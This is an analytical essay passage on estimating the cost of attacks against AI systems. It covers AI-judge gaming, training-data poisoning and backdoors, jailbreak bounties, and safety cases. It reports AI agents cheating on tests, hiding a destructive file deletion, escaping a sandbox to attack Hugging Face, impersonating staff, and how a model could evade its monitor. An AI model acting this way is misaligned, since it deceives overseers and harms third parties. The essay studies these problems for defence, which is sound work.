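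The cost of the attack can be measured by the number of verdicts it needs from the judge. For AlpacaEval, the researchers ran 384 rounds of improvement on ten sample questions. If each round took one verdict per question, that makes 3,840 verdicts, or about $38 assuming one cent each. On the same assumptions, the 64 rounds on four questions for MT-Bench would cost under $3. These estimates leave out the researchers' time, which probably mattered more, since their answer already had a 76.8% win rate on AlpacaEval before any automated improvement.

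MT-Bench was the hardest ranking to overturn by deleting votes when human experts did the judging. But an AI judge gave nearly full marks on the same benchmark to a nonsense answer repeated for every question, so well-written questions are not much protection by themselves. Anyone who read such an answer would have spotted the trick, though Zheng and colleagues expect that a determined cheat could produce subtler ones, which would presumably take more work.

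### Buying a share of the training data

AI models learn from huge collections of text and images, mostly taken from the web, so someone who plants material there may be able to change what a model learns. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. LAION-400M lists about 400 million images, so $60 would have bought control of 40,000 of them at 0.15 cents each. They estimated that $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets.

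These figures use asking prices from August 2022. They cover the price of controlling the data and don't show an effect on any model. Earlier experiments had changed a model's behaviour by corrupting 0.01% of its data, but the attacker in those experiments could alter both the images and their captions, while the $60 bought control of only the images.

The weakness was also easy to fix. The datasets were lists of links, and nothing checked whether the picture at each link had changed since the list was made. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted a check that detects changed files. The $60 figure therefore no longer applies to anyone who downloads one of those six datasets and runs the check.

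### Why 250 documents were enough

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of a language model's training data, which would make large models very hard to corrupt. One earlier study used 0.1%, which for a model trained on 260 billion tokens would mean planting 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor in a language model hardly depends on the model's size (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the text contains a particular trigger. The team trained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters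 (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and used a trigger that made the models produce gibberish.

Planting 250 documents worked at every model size, but 100 did not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which a commercial model charging $5 per million tokens would produce for about $2. The main expense would be getting a developer to collect the documents and keep them after filtering. The researchers avoided that expense by training the models themselves, so $2 is not the full cost of a backdoor.

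The effect was also narrow, chosen because the researchers could measure it during training, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with leading models. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the researchers had mixed in the planted text. A developer's ordinary training may therefore weaken some backdoors that no one has noticed.

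In fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, the number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The trigger made the model comply with requests it would otherwise have refused. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally, so an ordinary safety test could easily miss the problem.

### Prizes for beating safeguards

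A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards are supposed to block, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of them. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype defence, and 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it without success. In February 2025 it opened a newer version to the public as a challenge with eight levels. People spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to the four who got through every level. OpenAI offered $25,000 that year for a universal jailbreak of its safeguards against biological misuse.

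Contests run by outside companies have paid more in total. Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI models, has paid over $1 million in prizes across 19 contests since September 2024, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Contestants held 8.5 million conversations with the models, so the prizes come to about 12 cents per conversation.

Like software bounties, these sums reflect the sponsor's budget more than the difficulty of the task. Anthropic's $55,000 comes to about $15 per hour of participants' work, and most participants received nothing. Many presumably took part for fun or for their reputation, and a criminal who had to hire them would pay far more. The unclaimed $15,000 is just as hard to interpret, because the prototype resisted attacks partly by refusing too many harmless requests.

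Prizes also leave out jailbreaks that nobody reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who find a jailbreak lack a safe and reliable way to tell the AI company.

### Expert hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares how long AISI's own experts took to find a universal jailbreak for two leading models released six months apart. The experts needed ten minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and over seven hours for the second. At an assumed $200 an hour, the cost rose from about $33 to at least $1,400.

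Hours are a better unit than prizes because they measure work that somebody did. They don't change when a sponsor becomes more generous, and a tester can repeat the exercise on the next model. They still leave out a good deal:

- **Earlier work.** The ten minutes went on finding and applying a weakness that was already public, so they exclude the time of whoever discovered it. For the second model, the experts had to develop a new attack. Part of the fortyfold difference therefore depends on what other people had published.
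- **Skill.** AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts. Someone with better tools might take less.
- **Luck.** Each figure comes from one search, and a second team might have needed three hours or twenty.
- **Usefulness.** A model that complies may still give wrong answers, or answers that a novice couldn't follow.
- **Persistence.** The company can usually block a jailbreak once it learns of it, so the same hours may buy a year of access or a day.

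The time needed to develop a jailbreak also depends heavily on the topic. In spring 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking, according to The Decoder. This can't be compared directly with the earlier seven-hour result, which concerned biology, a topic companies defend more heavily. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

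By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and the time needed to break a model depended mainly on how much effort the company had put into its defences.

### From $58 to more than $14,000

An attacker can replace some of those expert hours with a program that tries many jailbreaks automatically. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI used such a program to estimate costs in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 guided by experts on each of four leading models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as explosives or hacking.

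| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 guided by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), notes that these figures measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's tools and are not market prices. It also says $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every area. The technical report makes a weaker claim, since it required success in only one area, and the experts found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

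About three in four of the experts' jailbreaks were universal on Grok, compared with one in sixteen of the random ones. If each jailbreak cost the same to try, an expert would spend about $5 to find a universal one, instead of $58. The dollar figure is less meaningful for experts because nearly all of the cost would be their own time.

The estimated minimum cost of $14,000 depends partly on how many attacks the testers tried. After 1,000 failures, the true success rate is probably below about 0.3%. Another 1,000 failures would halve that limit and roughly double the estimate, even though the safeguards would be no stronger. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so a determined attacker might find a cheaper method.

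*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes measuring the computation an attack uses, because two attacks that send the same number of requests can need very different amounts of it. In its tests, making a model larger strongly deterred the attacks that used the most computation but gave very little protection against those that used little. Within a single model, the computation needed varied up to fivefold between kinds of harmful request, so a single average per model would hide which kind gets through with the least computation.

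### Models that cheat on their own tests

Sometimes the model being tested corrupts the result without any outside attacker. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, may look up a published solution or tamper with the scoring program. This is called reward hacking, because training rewards models for high scores and some learn to get them without doing the work.

Cheating by an AI agent has no market price because nobody buys or sells it. The agent has no spending to recover and no profit to weigh against a penalty. Testers therefore measure how often agents cheat.

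In December 2026 Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The results included:

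| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates are imprecise. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%, so the order of the first few models could easily change if the test were repeated. The gap between the top and bottom models is much too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

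Cheating rates also depend on the tasks. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they passed honestly 26.1% of the time. The strictest instructions not to cheat cut the cheating rate from 33% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one set of instructions.

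Earlier audits had found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by NIST, the American standards agency, which found it in 0.3% of the records from a similar benchmark, and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. These percentages have different denominators and come from different models. NIST also searched old records collected for other purposes, and warns that its search tool may have missed cases.

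Asking a model whether it cheated is no substitute for an audit. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model it checked had tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI treats its counts as minimums because the AI monitor that produced them may have missed some attempts.

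The time needed to check tests can be estimated. AISI staff read the records of each published test by hand, which delays the results. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 1,518 runs in Kouremetis's audit would take one person about 380 hours, over 50 times as long as AISI's experts took to find the harder of the two biological jailbreaks.

Cheating can also harm outsiders. Faisal writes that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

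Agents that work together can learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before any had seen a teammate's work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. That fell to 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. A tester who catches a cheat therefore also has to hide it from the other agents.

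## Whether attack cost can measure robustness

Judging a system by what it costs to break is an old idea in computer security. In the early 2000s, customers couldn't tell which of two programs was more secure, so software companies had little to gain from making theirs safer. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed comparing programs by their "cost to break", the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw.

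### A reward that nobody claims

In Schechter's method, a company tests a competitor's program by offering to buy one working exploit for it. If somebody sells one for $100, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the program's cost to break is at most $100. The company tests its own program by offering a reward for every new flaw, repairing each one and leaving the offer open. When the reports stop, it can argue that finding another flaw costs more than the reward, because anybody who could find one for less would have claimed it.

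*Bug Auctions* (Ozment 2004) gives an example in which a company pays testers to report flaws in its product. Before release, the reward starts at $100 and rises by $1 a day until someone reports a flaw, then drops back to $100. Testers who wait for a higher reward risk losing it to someone else who finds the same flaw, so the company rarely overpays by much. After release, the company offers at least $250 for any security flaw and buys an exploit for a competitor's product for $100. Its own product is therefore harder to break than the competitor's, at least until the competitor repairs that flaw.

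This is a better measure than counting known flaws. In the example, outsiders report four flaws in the company's product after its release, and the competitor boasts that nobody has found any in its own. The boast is no evidence that the competitor's product is more robust, because nobody had been paid to look for flaws in it. A reward also covers attacks that the company hasn't thought of, which a fixed list of tests can't.

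### When an unclaimed reward is good evidence

The argument works only if skilled people know about the reward, can get the product and expect the company to pay. Schechter and Ozment both want a trusted third party to check the reports, and Ozment would have it hold the prize money as well. The testers must also have no better buyer. Crowdfense offers several times Apple's reward for some iPhone exploits, so an unclaimed reward from Apple might only mean that the finder sold elsewhere. Ozment adds that a dishonest tester can report a flaw and then sell it to criminals to use until it is fixed. As a partial remedy, Ozment suggests withholding some of the reward if attackers use the flaw before the fix.

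Even with honest testers, an unclaimed reward can overstate the cost of an attack. Suppose a search costs $5,000 and has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, so that finding one costs $25,000 on average. A tester who expects others to report half of the flaws first has a 10% chance of being paid for each search, and won't search for a reward of less than $50,000. A $40,000 reward would then go unclaimed, even though a criminal, who doesn't need to report the flaw first, could find one for $25,000 on average.

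The method is also expensive for products with many flaws. A company that advertises a $20,000 reward must pay it for every valid report, so fifty reports would cost $1 million. Ozment notes that reports often surge after release, when customers start using a product in ways the testers never tried.

AI companies could use the same method for their models' safeguards. Anthropic already has a programme on HackerOne through which researchers can submit possible hacking jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. But if researchers lack effective ways to report jailbreaks, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue, a lack of reports is weak evidence that a model is secure. The reports may also never stop, since AISI had broken every system it tested by December 2025. A company that keeps receiving reports can't claim any minimum attack cost, even one below the cost of a few days of expert work.

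### Upper limits and lower limits

The cost of an attack that testers find is only an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack. The defender needs a lower limit, an amount that no attack can cost less than, and testers can't establish one by finding successful attacks, however many they find.

Testers' costs are therefore much better evidence of weakness than of strength. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5's hacking safeguards at $24. Some of the successful jailbreaks used components that anyone could find in public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes. If a cheaper attack exists, the safeguards are even weaker than the $24 figure suggests, so the finding that they are weak still holds. The figure of more than $14,000 for the strongest models is much less informative, because it applies only to the kinds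 of attack that FAR.AI tried.

Defenders of the measure can reply that all practical security relies on failed searches for a cheaper attack. Schechter notes that cryptographers judge a cipher by what it would cost to break with the cheapest tools and the best known techniques. They trust it more as more experts try to break it and fail. This is reasonable for a cipher that stays the same for twenty years while mathematicians study it, but an AI model may be on sale for only a few months, and each update to its safeguards partly restarts the search.

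Testers can also compare two systems without knowing the cheapest attack on either. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort spent on each harmful request by the share of requests on which the attack succeeds:

**cost per success = average spending per request ÷ success rate**

If testers spend an average of $2 per request and 4% of requests succeed, each success costs $50. If requests to an undefended copy of the model cost the same and 80% succeed, each success costs $2.50, so the safeguards make this attack 20 times as expensive. The ratio is useful for choosing between safeguards, but $50 is still very little money. If no attempt succeeds, the cost per success is undefined, and testers can only report how much they spent.

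### What the attacker stands to gain

Schechter suggests that a system costing $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, but adds in a footnote the condition that the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. A thief who breaks software usually can, because thousands of organisations run the same program.

Schechter and Smith work out how far such a thief would go. A "parallel" thief automates the attack and robs many victims at once, before anyone can repair the flaw. Each extra victim adds loot but also adds to the risk of losing everything. If every victim adds the same loot and the same risk:

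**expected profit = (1 − victims × risk per victim) × victims × loot per victim**

If each victim yields $100 and adds 0.1% to the thief's risk, the thief does best by attacking 500 victims, for a 50% chance of keeping $50,000. The flaw is then worth an expected $25,000 to the thief. A victim who compared the $1,000 cost with the $100 it could lose would wrongly feel safe.

The payoff can also grow after somebody has measured the cost. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, analyses this problem for Bitcoin and similar systems, which rely on the cost of an attack instead of on laws. Bitcoin pays the computers that maintain its ledger about $250,000 for each block of transactions, or $36 million a day. Competition leads their owners to spend roughly what they earn, so the payment determines how much computing power an attacker has to match. In simplified form, the system is secure only if:

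**payment per block × number of blocks the attack lasts > value of the attack**

Matching the honest computers for six blocks, or about an hour, would cost an attacker around $1.5 million. To deter an attack worth $150 million, Bitcoin would have to pay a hundred times as much, or $3.6 billion a day, whether or not anybody attacked. The cost of this kind of security rises in proportion to what is at stake.

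Budish points out that a bank doesn't need enough guards to outfight every possible gang, because it can call the police, who protect many banks at once, and because the threat of prison deters robbers who might have beaten the guards. Attackers of a cryptocurrency would face a similar deterrent if an attack destroyed the value of their specialised equipment. Budish's rough calculations suggest that the same security would then cost a thousand to ten thousand times less.

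If an online ranking relies only on the price of fake accounts for protection, rigging it needs to become ten times as expensive when first place becomes ten times as valuable. Bitcoin has the same problem. Most rankings have other protections, though. Their operators can delete votes afterwards or ban a company that cheats, and one improvement to a filter protects every contest on the site. These protections are the cheapest to scale up, and they are the best reply to Budish's argument as it applies to AI evaluation. An estimate of attack cost should therefore include expected penalties and the chance that the operator reverses the result, as well as the cost of accounts and CAPTCHAs.

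### Attackers who don't want money

Terrorists, and saboteurs who want a system to collapse, may be willing to attack at a loss. They still have limited money, time and skill, so defenders can compare what an attack requires with what the attackers have. This comparison works for a lone amateur with some savings but works badly for governments, because they could afford nearly every attack on an AI ranking or model that researchers have priced.

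The attacker may also have a choice of targets. FAR.AI points out that someone seeking help with a crime can try several AI models, so public safety depends heavily on the weakest one available. A model that costs $14,000 to break adds little protection if a similarly capable one can be broken for $58. The developer's $14,000 figure may therefore be accurate but a poor measure of the risk to the public.

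### Defending against the test

Publishing the cost of an attack gives developers a reason to raise that cost. If a company's safeguards are ranked using one set of jailbreaks, the company can train its model to refuse those and do nothing about others. Attackers would then switch to the others, much as sellers of Google accounts got around phone checks by finding free phone numbers.

Testers can respond by changing their attacks or, as FAR.AI does, keeping some secret. But outsiders can't check a result if they don't know what the testers did. A standing reward avoids this trade-off by paying for any method that works. It still has the other difficulties Schechter describes, so a developer would do well to use both testers and a reward.

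### How quickly an estimate expires

Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $90,000 pays for work by AI models and $10,000 for accounts and other expenses. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. If the AI work in the attack gets cheaper at the same rate, the $90,000 falls to about $6,900 in a year, and the whole attack costs about $17,000. At Roodman's quarterly figure, a fall of 47%, the whole attack would cost about $58,000 after three months.

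The rate varies a lot between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems from two mathematics benchmarks fell 3.23-fold and 24.5-fold a year. Applying those rates to the same attack gives:

| Yearly fall in the price of AI work | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | $37,900 | $18,600 |
| 13-fold | $16,900 | $10,500 |
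| 24.5-fold | $13,700 | $10,100 |

After two years, the $10,000 in other expenses is more than half the cost at every rate. If AI had accounted for only half of the original $100,000, the attack would still cost about $54,000 after a year at the 13-fold rate. An estimate that lists AI costs separately is therefore much easier to update.

These illustrations are not forecasts, because finding an attack differs from answering exam questions and defenders also improve. For example, the cost of manipulating a Bitcoin contract on Polymarket rose sharply in August 2026, when Polymarket began using average prices to settle. AISI's experts also took far longer to break one model's biological safeguards than those of a model released six months earlier.

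Cheap AI work may not make the hardest attacks cheap. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek argues that finding flaws hasn't become cheap in general, citing the high top prices that brokers still offer for phone exploits. But those offers date from 2024, and Vlcek's employer, AISLE, sells a service that finds and fixes flaws.

### Safety cases that use attackers' effort

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a hypothetical developer could base one on the effort needed to get past its safeguards. Several of them work at AISI, and the example follows the institute's own guidance on evaluating safeguards. The developer's procedure is:

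1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent one route to large-scale harm.
2. A red team, people paid to attack the system, tries to get the requests answered. The developer records how many each person gets answered as the hours pass.
3. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that to the first team's time.
4. The developer estimates how long real attackers would keep trying, and how much harm they would cause with and without the model.

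The calculation in the last step is:

**expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success**

Safeguards lower the chance of success because they lead more attackers to give up. Suppose ten people a year make an attempt, and each would need 20 days with an unprotected model for a 10% chance of success. If 60% of them would persist for 20 days, there are 0.6 successes a year on average. Suppose the safeguards add 50 days and only 10% would persist for 70. The average falls to 0.1. If there would have been 0.05 successes a year without the model, the protected model adds 0.05 a year, which the developer can compare with the risk it is willing to accept.

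The example addresses several objections to cost as a measure. It defines the attacker as a novice with less than $30,000 and little or no relevant experience, and replaces financial payoff with the time such a person would spend. Its red team is more skilled than those novices, so the measured effort is more likely to be a true lower bound. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks and buys them on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay. Testing continues after release, and the developer has a month to respond if the estimated risk is heading above the limit.

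Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still had a lot of work to do. A month's delay would be too long for an attack that takes a few days, a problem they leave open.

The weakest inputs are how many people would try an attack and how long they would persist, which experts have to estimate because no red team can measure them. If 30% of the attackers in the illustration, instead of 10%, would last 70 days, the number of successes triples, however carefully the developer measured the 70 days. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it more helpful than having no model. That seems right for comparing safeguards, because the same guesses apply to each safeguard, but the model is less convincing as proof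 that a risk is below a fixed limit.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is simpler. It lists attacks that a model should withstand, based on defences that other developers already use, so nobody has to guess how many attackers there are. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. But it doesn't estimate how much risk remains when a model passes.

### What an estimate should report

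A single dollar figure leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. The following invented example, for an AI leaderboard, shows what a usable estimate would include:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Size of the change | From fourth place to first, clear of the other models' margins of error |
| Persistence | Still first after seven days |
| Chance of success | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Type of attacker | An outsider who can program but has no access to the model's records |
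| Defences active | The live site's logins, CAPTCHAs and vote filters |
| Date | November 2026 |
| Cost against payoff | $4,000 per attempt, including $1,500 for AI; publicity worth about $50,000 |

Dividing $4,000 by the success rate gives about $6,700 per success. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%, so the cost per success could be between roughly $4,600 and $15,300. Even the upper figure is far below $50,000, so the leaderboard is poorly protected against this attacker.

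A measure of how well a model's safeguards resist attack has to state the topic the attacker wanted help with. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI needed five hours to get help with biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Testers should also publish their failed searches for attacks, with the hours and money spent, because those are the only evidence for a lower limit on attack cost.

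### A public leaderboard

Attack cost measures the robustness of a public leaderboard fairly well. The manipulators are mostly outside the system, the change in rank is easy to measure, and a company can put at least a rough value on the publicity. The main gap is that researchers have only simulated the attacks. Their estimates of the cost of reaching first place ranged from a few hundred dollars to about $453,000, depending on the assumed defences.

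The operator could fill that gap without misleading the public. It could hire outside testers to vote on the live site with accounts they had bought, and have a third party keep a list of those accounts. The public ranking would leave out the testers' votes, while a private copy would include any that got past the filters. Comparing the two would show how far the testers had moved a model in the ranking, and their spending could be set against that. The staff who run the filters shouldn't know which accounts belong to testers, because they might then catch those accounts too easily.

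Such a test would still miss any advantage that the rules allow. A developer that privately tests 27 versions of a model and releases the luckiest one hasn't attacked anything, so the operator must first decide whether that counts as manipulation.

### Paid human raters

Developers also pay people to compare models' answers, and a manipulator could bribe some of these raters. Suppose two models are equally good, each honest rater is equally likely to prefer either, and 20 of 200 raters take $500 each to favour one model. If one rater judges each pair of answers, the favoured model wins 55% of the time. If three raters judge each pair and the majority decides, it wins about 57.5% of the time.

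The same $10,000 gets the briber more under the second method, at about $1,300 per percentage point compared with $2,000, even though that method looks safer. Majority voting removes random errors but amplifies a slight bias across many pairs. An estimate of the cost therefore has to account for how the company combines the ratings, as well as the bribe a rater would accept.

Unlike anonymous voters, raters are known to the company, which can dismiss them, refuse to pay them, or slip in pairs where one answer is obviously worse. Budish finds that Bitcoin lacks these kinds of protection, which make bribery riskier without making each rating more expensive. To measure their effect, the company could have testers offer bribes to a random sample of raters and see how many accept, how many report the offer and how much the ratings change. Raters would need to know in advance that such tests take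 place, and knowing this would discourage some from accepting a real bribe.

Attack cost doesn't measure distortion that nobody paid for. For example, a rater who lets a chatbot do the work may distort the results without having been bribed.

### A model that monitors another

Some developers use one AI model to monitor another and raise an alarm if it misbehaves. If the threat is a person trying to get a harmful task past the monitor, the methods in the safety case apply. Testers can measure how long people take to succeed and compare that with how long an attacker would persist.

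The methods largely fail if the monitored model is itself the threat. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report on three events in October 2026 in which AI agents undergoing another organisation's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff. The agents reached no private data.

Schechter's argument fails here because a model with a reason to evade its monitor would gain more from keeping its method secret than from any reward for revealing it. An unclaimed reward therefore would not show that the monitor is hard to evade. A test in which the model fails to get past the monitor is also hard to interpret, since the model may not have tried.

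Clymer and colleagues recognise that their safety case depends on the model behaving in tests as it does in use. They argue that it would, partly because helping novices cause harm is unlikely to serve the model's goals. That is reasonable for their example, but it doesn't carry over to a monitor, because a model with almost any goal that its developers would block could gain by avoiding detection.

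The best reply is that testers can attack the monitor themselves or train a separate copy of the model to evade it, so they don't need the monitored model's cooperation. Any method that succeeds reveals a real weakness, whatever the original model would have done. But this again gives only an upper limit on how hard the monitor is to evade. If every attempt fails, testers can't rule out that the copy performed below its ability or that the original could use a better method.

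The model has no outlay to recover, so its chance of success depends on how many attempts it gets before somebody stops it. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the monitor. If the developer shuts the model down the first time the monitor catches it, the chance of success is 1%. If the model can make 200 independent attempts, the chance is 87%. If the developer runs 1,000 copies and each gets one attempt, about ten will succeed. A useful test of a monitor would therefore measure how often it catches an attempt, how many attempts the model can make across all its copies, and how quickly the developer acts on an alarm.
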